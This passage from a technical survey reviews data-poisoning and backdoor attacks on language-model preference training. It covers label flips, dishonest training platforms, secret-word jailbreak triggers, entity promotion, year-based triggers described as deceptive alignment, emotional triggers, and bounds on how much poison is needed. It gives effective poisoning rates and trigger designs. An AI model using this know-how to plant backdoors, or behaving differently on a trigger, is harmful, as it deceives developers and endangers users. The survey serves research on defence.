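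The larger reductions in label flips weakened the attack. On HH-RLHF, RankPoison lengthened Phi-3.5-mini's answers by 55% on average, while the optimised attack, with 30% fewer flips, lengthened them by only 27%. The effect on the Llama models was also smaller, but their results varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise. The comparison used RankPoison with the full 5% of labels flipped, so it is unclear whether RankPoison would have worked as well as the optimised attack at 3.5%.

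The theory also shows that richer features can help defenders if the features stay fixed during training. A richer set can only raise the minimum number of flips, because the attack that uses fewer flips has more equations to satisfy. In practice, developers train the features along with the reward, and in that case Kusaka and colleagues can give only a pessimistic lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs.

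Yang and colleagues look at the same question from the side of the target. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the model the attacker wants. It measures how strongly the honest labels pull away from that model. Every feature vector in their setting has a length of at most one, so a single flip can shift the gradient by no more than $2\beta$. To cancel the honest pull exactly, the attacker needs a number of flips

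$$|F| \geq \frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2}{2\beta}$$

They also give conditions under which no set of $K$ flips can succeed. If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the shifts from individual flips, exact success is impossible when $\|g^\dagger\|_2 > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|_2$, where $\|V\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $V$ can stretch a vector. A developer worried about a specific target could check whether this inequality holds. If it doesn't, an attack may still be impossible.

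Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues propose a thorough search for small datasets and a fast greedy method that repeatedly picks the flip most closely aligned with the shift still needed. They tested both on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, choosing seven labels to flip and using the model those flips would produce as the target. Both methods recovered all seven flips, the greedy one in about 0.0001 seconds and the thorough one in 0.7 seconds. The retrained model's probabilities were a distance of 0.012 from the target's and 0.224 from the clean model's.

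This test shows that an attacker can quickly find a small solution when one exists. Because the researchers built the solution in, the test doesn't show whether the targets that attackers care about have small solutions. Seven flips out of 50 are also 14% of the data. In a larger test with ten flips among 401 comparisons, the greedy method did better when the pairs differed clearly in their features.

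### Who can choose among all the labels

In most of these experiments the attacker picks the best flips from the entire dataset, but an ordinary annotator sees only her own batch. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators labelled PKU-SafeRLHF, so four dishonest ones could poison nearly 6% of it. That is more than RankPoison's 5%, but the four would have to flip every label they were given, even where the flip worked against their goal. If they flipped only the most useful 5% of their own labels, they would change about 0.3% of the dataset, well below the 1% at which RankPoison failed.

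The phone annotator faces the same difficulty. As one of 40 annotators, she raises the share of relevant pairs in which the reply with praise wins from 50% to only 51.25%. If the reward model scores all such praise alike, the reward gap becomes 0.05, and with $\beta$ at 0.5 the trained model's odds for praise rise from 1 to about 1.1. Eight colluding annotators would raise the share to 60% and the odds to 2.25. With a weaker penalty, $\beta$ at 0.1, she alone would raise the odds to about 1.6.

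Wu and colleagues tested attackers who could see and change only part of the data. The attackers' success fell fairly slowly as that part shrank, but the tests covered only the simulated robots and the Atari games. How much partial access would help an attacker against language models is still largely unmeasured.

Some attackers can see all the preference data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a company or researcher who gives preference data to a dishonest training platform. Many developers use other people's software for RLHF. TRL, an open-source library for it, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025. The dishonest platform uses a classifier to find preference pairs on a topic the attacker cares about, then flips some or all of their labels before training the reward model. Customers whose data doesn't cover that topic receive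 untampered results, which makes the attack harder to discover.

In the experiment, the customer wants to reduce hate speech. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, and their classifier marked a quarter of them as containing hate speech. They flipped the preference labels on between 25% and 100% of that quarter, or about 6% to 25% of all 6,192 pairs. They chose which hate-speech pairs to flip at random, instead of ranking them as RankPoison does.

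Flipping every targeted label cut the accuracy of a reward model based on DistilBERT, a small language model, from 65.7% to 59.1%. The accuracy of one based on GPT-2 fell only from 66.7% to 63.4%, and was slightly higher with half of the targeted labels flipped than with a quarter. The poisoned reward models generally gave higher scores to text related to hate speech. Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, the largest with 762 million parameters. A clean reward model tended to score the resulting text lower than text from versions trained without poisoning, but the size and shape of the change varied between models.

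This is fairly weak evidence of harm. The final measurement is a distribution of scores from a small reward model that was right about two-thirds of the time, and no people judged the text. Entezami and Naseh recommend a large human evaluation for that reason. The threat model is more persuasive than the measurements, because a platform can see every label without stealing data. The platform also controls the training software, so it could alter the model directly instead. Under a taxonomy based on access, this attack belongs with supply-chain attacks, even though a dishonest annotator could change the data in the same way.

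| Study | What the attacker sees | Largest model tested | Share of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | All the data; only part in some robot and game tests | 7 billion parameters | 0.3–10% |
| Wang and colleagues | All the data, plus a clean reward model or public classifier | 13 billion | 5% in the main tests |
| Kusaka and colleagues | All the data and the model's features | 13 billion | 3.5–4.6% after savings |
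| Yang and colleagues | All the data and the features | A log-linear model | 2.5% and 14% |
| Entezami and Naseh | All the data a customer uploads | 762 million | About 6–25% |

None of these experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and it is hard to predict what would happen with a larger one. RankPoison worked about equally well on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, with 73.1% and 73.7% of answers longer than the clean model's. In the theory of Kusaka and colleagues, scale has opposing effects, since larger models usually have more features, which makes attacks harder, while larger datasets give the attacker more pairs to choose from.

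## Attacks that insert preference pairs and hidden triggers

An attacker who can write prompts or responses, and not just reverse the labels on existing pairs, can teach a model something that no honest pair contains, such as an advertisement or a secret word that stops it refusing harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr (2023) started most of the research on such attacks with *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Shi and colleagues had already put a trigger into a reward model, but only to make a language model misjudge the sentiment of a text.

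### How a backdoor passes through a reward model

Consider an annotator who ends her prompts with a secret word and marks the more harmful of two responses as preferred. Nobody else's prompts contain the word, and everybody else prefers the harmless response. The reward model has to fit both sets of pairs at once. In a simplified version, its score is

$$r(x,y) = \big(a - b\,t(x)\big)\,h(y)$$

where $h(y)$ measures how harmless response $y$ is, and $t(x)$ is 1 if prompt $x$ contains the secret word and 0 if it doesn't. The honest pairs determine $a$, which comes out positive. The annotator's pairs determine $a - b$, which comes out negative. Honest annotators cannot outvote her, however many they are, because none of their pairs has any bearing on $a - b$. Her pairs also leave $a$ unchanged, so the reward model stays accurate on ordinary prompts.

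In a label-only attack without a trigger, by contrast, each reversed label competes with honest labels on similar prompts. A real network doesn't follow the formula exactly, because it uses the same parameters for prompts with and without the trigger and stops training before the fit is perfect. The number of poisoned pairs therefore still matters.

Reinforcement learning then has to pass the reversed preference on to the language model. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the preference always transfers, but in practice the algorithm can only reinforce responses that the language model generates during training. If the secret word never appears in the prompts for this step, the model gets no reward for responding differently to it. If the word appears but the model rarely generates a harmful response, the algorithm has little to reinforce. A reward model that scores the harmful response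 only slightly higher than the harmless one will produce only a slight shift in the language model.

### A secret word that switches off refusals

Rando and Tramèr based their threat model on how Anthropic collected feedback in 2022. An annotator writes a prompt, sees two responses from a model without safety training, and marks the less harmful one. The attacker is one of these annotators, so she controls the prompt and the label but writes neither response. She wants to create a universal backdoor, a secret trigger word that makes the model comply with any harmful request. The model should stay safe when the word is absent, so that nobody notices the backdoor.

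They simulated her by adding the trigger to some prompts in Anthropic's public harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 pairs, and reversing the labels on those pairs. They then trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the smaller reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the harmless response higher, and the result after reinforcement learning with PPO.

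| Poisoning rate | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Final language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | Safe |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | – |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No universal backdoor |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No universal backdoor |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Backdoor |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Stronger backdoor |

Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to make the reward model prefer the more harmful response in most test pairs that contained the trigger. If the trigger reversed every judgement, accuracy on those pairs would be about 27%, and it was close to that when 5% of the data was poisoned. Accuracy without the trigger never fell, and the larger reward model behaved similarly.

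Backdooring the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data as backdooring the reward model. Rando and Tramèr tested the language model on 224 prompts and used a clean reward model to score its responses for harmfulness. The backdoor appeared at a 5% poisoning rate for both model sizes. Average harmlessness on prompts without the trigger held steady, but this average can overstate how well the models still work. In several of the samples they print, the models poisoned at 10% respond to such prompts with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but doesn't answer the prompt.

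One reason for the gap is that the attacker no longer chooses or labels the responses during reinforcement learning and can influence it only through her prompts. Even this influence requires the developer to reuse the reward model's prompts in the later step, an assumption Rando and Tramèr call crucial. At a rate of 0.5%, the trigger would appear about 210 times in one pass through the data, and at 5% about 2,100 times. If the language model gave a harmful response to one in a hundred of those prompts, it would receive the wrong reward about twice at the lower rate and 21 times at the higher.

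The number of encounters is only part of the explanation. With 3% of the data poisoned, the backdoor appeared after two passes of reinforcement learning. It was weaker than the backdoor from a single pass at 5%, even though two passes at 3% give more encounters, about 2,550. The reward model's confidence probably explains the rest, since it grew with the poisoning rate. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF is robust to poisoning because it already has to handle honest disagreement among annotators. This is less convincing, because the reward model was trained on the same noisy labels and was compromised at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

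Narrower attacks again needed less data. When the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, 3% was enough after one pass, but the backdoor had limited effect on other harmful topics. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data produced no universal backdoor, so the spread to new subjects came from reinforcement learning. The later *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the attack doesn't require a reward model. It plants a jailbreak trigger during training on verifiable rewards, where the model is rewarded for answers that can be checked, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

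Five per cent of Anthropic's data is more than 2,000 pairs, and Rando and Tramèr concede that an attack on this scale may be impractical. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025), which also found that an attacker may need to add many pairs to mislead offline RLHF. A developer could make the attack harder by having one person write each prompt and another rank the responses. Rando and Tramèr mention this option, which Anthropic had not explored because a single annotator gave good results.

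### Steering what a model says about a company

A secret trigger word would not help a company that wants free advertising, because its customers would never type it. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who adds complete pairs to a public preference dataset so that the model will mention a chosen entity, favourably or unfavourably. They tested six entities, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. To create the planted responses, they used Google's PaLM 2 to rewrite good responses so that they included the entity. Some of the inserted pairs reward a mention of the entity, and others teach the reward model to distinguish the wanted sentiment from its opposite.

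One attack added 3,500 pairs (1% of the original data) to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose labels come from Reddit votes, and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary pairs. Given a planted response and the good response it was based on, they preferred the planted one between 80% and 95% of the time, depending on the dataset and the sentiment. A clean reward model already preferred the planted response 65% of the time on the Reddit data, compared with 22% on HH-RLHF, so the poison explains less of the result on the Reddit data.

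For reinforcement learning, Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N training instead of PPO. The language model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on the picks. After three rounds, they counted an attack as successful if the share of top-ranked responses mentioning the target entity with the wanted sentiment had kept increasing and reached at least 10%. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of entity, sentiment and dataset. In 10 of the 12 attempts at favourable mentions, the share reached 95% or more. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases their share stayed at or below 3%.

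Best-of-N makes it easy to see where such an attack fades. If a share $p$ of the language model's responses contains the wanted mention, the chance that the reward model has at least one to pick from is

$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

This is 3% when $p$ is 0.1%, 28% when $p$ is 1% and 82% when $p$ is 5.3%. In the experiments, every attack succeeded when the language model produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its samples before the first round. The planted responses were also in the supervised fine-tuning data, which helped raise that share. An attacker who could reach only the reward model would have to choose an entity that the language model already mentions fairly often.

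The attack also needs a strongly biased reward model. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model scored the planted response higher in at least 82.8% of comparisons. A clean reward model selected few responses containing the attacker's intended mention until most of the poisoned language model's responses contained it.

The attack was so effective that some models mentioned the entity in almost every response, whatever the question. Users would soon notice if a chatbot brought up Coca Cola when they asked about tax. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that the attacker may therefore prefer to use a trigger, which limits the mentions to certain prompts.

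### Twenty-two models under the same attacks

These experiments covered only a few models. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, ran a common set of attacks on 22, or 21 in Fu and colleagues' first version. They trained the models mainly with DPO. The benchmark has two types of attack with four scenarios each:

- Content injection makes the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The attacker rewrites the preferred response to include the name, in 3% of HH-RLHF.
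- Alignment deterioration makes the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The attacker reverses pairs that differ on the chosen quality, in 5% of a dataset called UltraFeedback.

Both attacks use the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt as the trigger. For content injection, attack success is the share of responses to triggered prompts that mention the name, minus the same share for a clean model. For alignment deterioration, success is the drop in the score that a separate reward model gives for the chosen quality.

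Across the four names, content injection succeeded on average in 82% of responses from Qwen-1.5-14B and less than 1% from Yi-1.5-9B. Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably safer and that the effect of size varies between model families. In the families with results for more than one size, the pattern is clearer for one attack than for the other.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
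|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 7, 14, 32 | 31, 78, 54 | 27.6, 30.9, 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24.5, 28.7 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20.2, 24.0 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13.1, 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20.1, 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2.3, 0.7 | 24.1, 26.9 |

Model size has no consistent effect on content injection, but under alignment deterioration the larger model in every family lost more quality, possibly because it had more to lose. The scores for content injection also depend heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was "What do you think?", the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B raised mentions of Tesla by only 6 percentage points, but a rare word raised them by 97. A low score in the benchmark therefore does not mean that a model is robust. Words that look out of place make better triggers, but they are also easier for a defender to spot.

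Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises roughly in a straight line with the rate. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, they fitted

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ the poisoning rate. They take this as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the formula implies nearly the opposite. It puts mentions at 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% at a rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Small amounts do almost nothing here, and each further percentage point multiplies the effect by about four. The line is a rough guide at best. For Qwen-1.5-14B, their fit predicts mentions of Tesla in about 6% of responses at a rate of 3%, while the main experiment measured an increase of 65 percentage points.

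The third finding is that triggers can work even if they were absent from the training data. Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 in clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned pairs. After training, Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave any year from 2020 to 2023, and 27 for 2024 and 2025. It also scored only 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, which were not in the data. Version numbers gave similar results. The model had learned something like "after 2023" instead of two particular strings, so a defender who found and blocked the strings in the data would miss other triggers.

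Fu and colleagues call this experiment a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once in use. The experiment shows that a model can tie its behaviour to a cue about when it is running. But the attacker chose the cue and labelled the data on both sides of the time boundary, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would develop such behaviour by itself.

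### Triggers without fixed wording

A defender can search for a trigger phrase that recurs in hundreds of poisoned prompts. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the phrase with a paraphrase of each prompt, so the triggers can all differ. The paraphrases share a subtle feature of wording that a strong language model can detect but a weak one misses. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough for the attack to work. A simpler version, which put every poisoned prompt in an informal style, did not work reliably at low poisoning rates.

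In *GREAT* (October 2025), Dutta, Xu and colleagues used a category of input as the trigger: violent requests made in an angry tone. The attacker wants the model to give harmful answers to these requests and behave normally otherwise. The attacker is again an annotator who can add text to prompts and reverse labels. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate more than 5,000 angry sentences on subjects from sport to family quarrels, and poisoned the data with a varied selection of them. They then tested the model on angry sentences that were not in its training data. The table compares this attack with one that uses a fixed secret word, both on Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO.

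| Attack | Poisoning rate | Harmful answers, triggers seen in training | Harmful answers, unseen angry sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | 1% | 71% | 48% |
| GREAT | 1% | 69% | 72% |
| Fixed word | 10% | 87% | 51% |
| GREAT | 10% | 86% | 86% |

Results were about the same for angry sentences on topics absent from the training triggers, so the model had evidently learned to react to anger and not just to particular sentences. In simulated conversations where a user reacted angrily to refusals up to three times, the model gave in 75% of the time.

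However, the raw rates overstate the attack's effect because the models were not very safe to begin with. The model that had learned only the fixed word gave harmful answers to about half of the angry violent requests even when that word was absent, and both models gave harmful answers to about a quarter of normal inputs. GREAT's advantage over the fixed word, 24 percentage points at 1% and 34 at 10%, better measures what the emotional trigger added.

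### Targeted poisoning, backdoor or misuse

Attacks that use the same access to preference data can fall into different classes, depending on the attacker's goal. Suppose someone adds 2,000 pairs to a public dataset. If the prompts all ask about phones and the preferred responses praise one maker, the closest class is targeted poisoning, in the form that affects a whole subpopulation of inputs. If the prompts cover every subject and the preferred responses praise the maker only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, the attack is backdoor poisoning. If the phrase instead makes the preferred responses comply with harmful requests, planting it is backdoor poisoning and using it is misuse.

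| Attack | Inputs that bring out the behaviour | Who gains when it appears | Closest NIST class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Any harmful request with the secret word | The person typing the word | Backdoor poisoning, then misuse |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Nearly all prompts | The entity's supporters or opponents | Data poisoning, as an integrity violation |
| Fu and colleagues, content injection | Any prompt with the trigger sentence | The advertiser or campaigner | Backdoor poisoning |
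| Dutta and colleagues | Violent requests in an angry tone | Somebody who wants such users to do harm | Backdoor or targeted poisoning |

Researchers do not agree on these classes either. Baumgärtner and colleagues stress that their attack assumes no trigger word, yet they write in their conclusion that it installs a backdoor in the reward model. Dutta and colleagues list the same attack among those with fixed triggers and describe its triggers as a small set of natural phrases. They seem to treat the entity's name as the trigger, although in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments the model produces the name and the user need not mention it.

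GREAT is harder to place because its trigger is spread over a distribution of inputs. NIST (2025) defines a backdoor by a pattern that the affected inputs contain, and a subpopulation by shared features or by clusters in the model's internal representation. Dutta and colleagues selected their angry sentences by clustering such representations, so their attack fits both definitions. They place it themselves at the intersection of the two. In formal terms, each attack changes the model's behaviour on a set

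$$\{x : T(x) = 1\}$$

and the classes differ only in the test $T$. For a fixed trigger, $T$ looks for a string. For a subpopulation, it looks for a property such as a topic, and nothing in the mathematics marks the point where a string becomes a property. Fu and colleagues' years are already somewhere in between.

We can still separate the classes by asking whether somebody can add the trigger to a request without changing what the request asks for. A secret word passes this test because it can follow any question, but a topic fails because changing a question's subject from tax to phones makes it a different question. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests a topic trigger with DPO. Its poisoned models express a negative view of AI when a prompt concerns AI, even if the user has not asked for an opinion. The paper calls this a backdoor, but by this test it is much closer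 to the annotator who favours one phone maker. GREAT partly fits both classes, because a user can add anger to any violent request but cannot add violence to a request for a recipe without changing what it asks for.

Whether GREAT leads to misuse depends on whether the user triggers the backdoor knowingly. An angry user who has never heard of the backdoor is not circumventing anything, and the harmful answer is an integrity violation by the attacker. Someone who knows about the backdoor can feign anger to get the same answer, which would be misuse. A reader could not tell the two cases apart from an incident report that contained only the prompt and the answer.

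The blurred boundary makes defence harder. NIST warns that methods which reconstruct the trigger or inspect the model generally assume a fixed pattern, and would work poorly against triggers based on meaning. It also cites a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Anger is such a feature, and honest annotators may well prefer different responses to angry prompts. Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences on a poisoned Llama-3.2-1B. The best, which merges the model with others, cut the rate of harmful answers to unseen angry sentences from 76% to 53%. None of the others brought it below 70%. When they used a language model to audit the training data, it caught more of the poisoned prompts if they specified that the trigger was emotional, but a developer would not normally know that in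 advance.

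## How the training method and stage change the attack

Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as many poisoned pairs to backdoor a language model as to backdoor its reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, so backdooring a model trained with it might take fewer poisoned pairs. NIST classifies the attack as backdoor poisoning regardless of the training method and of whether the model later trains on clean data that might undo the backdoor.

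### The same backdoor under DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, repeated the attack on Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each. They report that, on the same harmlessness data, the attack needs to poison only 0.5% of the pairs to work against DPO, compared with at least 4% for RLHF with PPO.

The low figure holds only if the attacker chooses the pairs well. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. To choose them, the attacker first trains a clean model with DPO, scores each pair by the reward gap in the DPO loss, and poisons the pairs with the highest scores. These are the pairs the clean model gets right most confidently, so reversing them creates the largest errors and therefore the largest changes to the parameters.

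The table shows results for Llama-2 after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. The last two columns show how much the trigger lowered the scores a clean reward model gave the answers.

| Poisoning rate | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, chosen pairs | Drop in reward, random pairs | Drop in reward, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
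| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs had as much effect as poisoning a random 4% by GPT-4's ratings, and somewhat less by the reward model's scores. The effect took time to build up, and the rating at 0.5% was only 2.09 after two passes. A smaller $\beta$ made the models easier to poison.

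Rando and Tramèr found that choosing pairs by their reward gap did not help against PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that learning in two steps, first the reward and then the behaviour, protects PPO against efficient attacks. But an attacker who wants to exploit DPO by choosing pairs needs the whole dataset and a clean model of the right kind. Among the top 0.5% of pairs selected using each model, Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common, while Llama-2 shared almost none with either. A filter that removed the pairs with the lowest loss also caught 60% of the chosen pairs but did poorly against randomly poisoned ones. An annotator who poisons whatever pairs she receives is closer to the random case.

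The figure for PPO comes from Rando and Tramèr's paper, so the two methods were not tested under identical conditions. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, because they picked pairs at random from the same preference data for both methods. DPO was still much easier to poison in their experiment on Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model. Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data led to harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered requests, while poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on the final model.

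One likely reason is that DPO trains on the recorded responses even if the model would not have written them, while PPO can only reinforce what the model writes. Sanderson and colleagues had first taught their models to refuse harmful requests, which left PPO with few harmful answers to reinforce. This may be why 5% was too little in their experiments, although it was enough for Rando and Tramèr.

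### How many pairs it takes to install a whole policy

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many pairs an attacker must add to give the trained model an entire policy of her choosing. A policy is the model's full set of probabilities over responses to every prompt. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{D} |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\pi^\dagger - \pi^L\|_1 \leq \epsilon, \quad \pi^L = L(\bar{D} \cup D, \mu)$$

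Here $\bar{D}$ is the honest dataset, with $\bar{n}$ pairs, and $D$ is the set of pairs the attacker adds. The training method $L$ starts from the model $\mu$ and produces the policy $\pi^L$, which must be within $\epsilon$ of the target $\pi^\dagger$. The distance is the sum of the differences in response probabilities, with each prompt weighted by how often it occurs.

The attacker knows the honest data, the starting model and the training method. She cannot alter honest pairs, but she can write a pair whose two responses differ in their features in any way she likes. Rewards are sums of fixed features with weights $\omega$. Policies have parameters $\theta$ and take the log-linear form that Yang and colleagues used. Both training methods penalize the size of what they learn, with strength $\lambda$.

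For RLHF with a KL penalty and single responses to prompts, the smallest sufficient number of added pairs satisfies

$$n_{\text{RLHF}} \leq \left\lceil \frac{\lambda \|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar{n}\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{\xi} \right\rceil$$

where $\omega^\dagger$ contains the reward weights that make the target policy optimal, and $\xi \approx 0.278$ is the largest value of $x/(1+e^x)$. The bound grows with the honest dataset and with the size of the reward the attacker has to create. For 40,000 honest pairs, $\lambda = 1$ and $\|\omega^\dagger\| = 1$, it is about 287,000 pairs, or seven times the honest data.

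For DPO, Nika and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Leaving out the rounding, and taking a very small tolerance in the upper bound, these are

$$n_{\text{DPO}} \lesssim \frac{\bar{n}\beta + \lambda}{\xi}\,\|\bar\theta - \theta^\dagger\|\,\big(3\|\theta^\dagger\| + \|\theta_\mu\|\big)$$

$$n_{\text{DPO}} \geq \frac{\lambda}{\xi}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\| - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 - \bar{n}$$

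The target policy has parameters $\theta^\dagger$, the starting model has parameters $\theta_\mu$, and training on the honest data alone would give parameters $\bar\theta$. The tolerance $\epsilon'$ limits how far the learned parameters may be from $\theta^\dagger$. The upper bound grows with the distance between $\theta^\dagger$ and $\bar\theta$, and the lower bound grows with the distance between $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_\mu$.

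Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target moves away from the starting model. This seems to contradict the experiments, but the theoretical comparison is weak. They divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF, so the result is informative only when the lower bound is above zero. With 40,000 honest pairs and $\lambda = 1$, that requires a target more than about 106 units from the starting model. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this condition and argue that attackers' targets are usually far away.

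The penalty $\lambda$ also affects the two methods differently. If there is no honest data and both methods use the same features, substituting $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_\mu)$ turns one learning problem into the other, except that the penalty for DPO becomes $\lambda/\beta^2$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO would need 100 times as many poisoned pairs, entirely because of the penalty. The DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues proposed has no such penalty, and with $\lambda$ at zero the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

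### Why low poisoning rates and large bounds are compatible

The experiments and the theory differ in what the attacker wants, what she may change and what counts as success.

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker changes | Test of success | Poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor under DPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | Prompts and labels | More harmful answers | 0.5% chosen, 4–5% random |
| General harm under DPO | Harmful answers to any request | Labels | More harmful answers | 25% chosen, 50% random |
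| Promotion in a reward model | One outcome scores higher | Labels | Outcome equals or beats its competitors | 0.3% in the easiest case |
| Whole-policy attack | Every response probability | Adds pairs of her own design | Average distance below $\epsilon$ | Upper bound grows with honest data |

The first two rows come from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who used the same data and training method for both. Without a trigger, the attacker needed about 50 times as many pairs, because honest labels then conflict with the attacker's. Wu and colleagues' promotion attack also had no trigger, but its aim was much narrower.

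The whole-policy formulation hardly covers backdoors. Its distance between policies weights prompts by how often they occur, so a trigger that ordinary users never type adds almost nothing to it. A backdoored model and a clean one could be nearly identical by this measure.

Adding pairs is also less efficient than flipping labels if the pairs are otherwise alike. A flip removes an honest vote as well as adding a false one, so an attacker could reverse a majority of 80 to 20 with 31 flips but would have to add 61 new pairs to do the same. Nika and colleagues leave label flipping to future work.

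An upper bound gives a number of pairs that is enough for an attack, but far fewer may also be enough. An attack could succeed with 200 pairs even if the bound were 287,000, so a high bound doesn't assure a developer that an attack needs many pairs.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

Preference poisoning studies usually report the poisoned share of the data, which may be the wrong unit for backdoors. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They generally trained larger models on more text, as is usual, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger.

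With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models trained on more clean text, which diluted the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

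Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success. They found similar behavior in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

They tested only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning data, so the result is not established for preference pairs. They also note that earlier work on preference backdoors, including Rando and Tramèr's and Fu and colleagues', did not examine how success depends on the mix of clean and poisoned data. A direct test would use the same 212 poisoned pairs as Rando and Tramèr's lowest poisoning rate while increasing the clean data from 42,500 pairs to a million. This would cut the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 0.02%.

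Whether an attacker needs more poisoned pairs as the dataset grows probably depends on whether the attack uses a trigger. With a trigger, a fixed number of poisoned pairs might still work on the reward model, although the trigger would appear less often in the language model's training if the developer drew prompts from a larger pool. Without a trigger, extra honest labels on the same subject make the attack harder. Reversing an 80% majority takes 31 flipped labels if there are 100 comparisons and 301 if there are 1,000.

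### Poison at successive stages

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether later training removes a backdoor from an earlier stage, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, PPO or both. Their fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) made the model comply with more than 90% of triggered requests. Clean DPO or PPO then reduced compliance to almost zero.

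The backdoor was still there, however, and poisoning a little of the later preference data reactivated it in Qwen3 1.7B trained with DPO.

| Share of refusal examples poisoned | Share of DPO pairs poisoned | Harmful answers to triggered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 0 | 2% | 100% |

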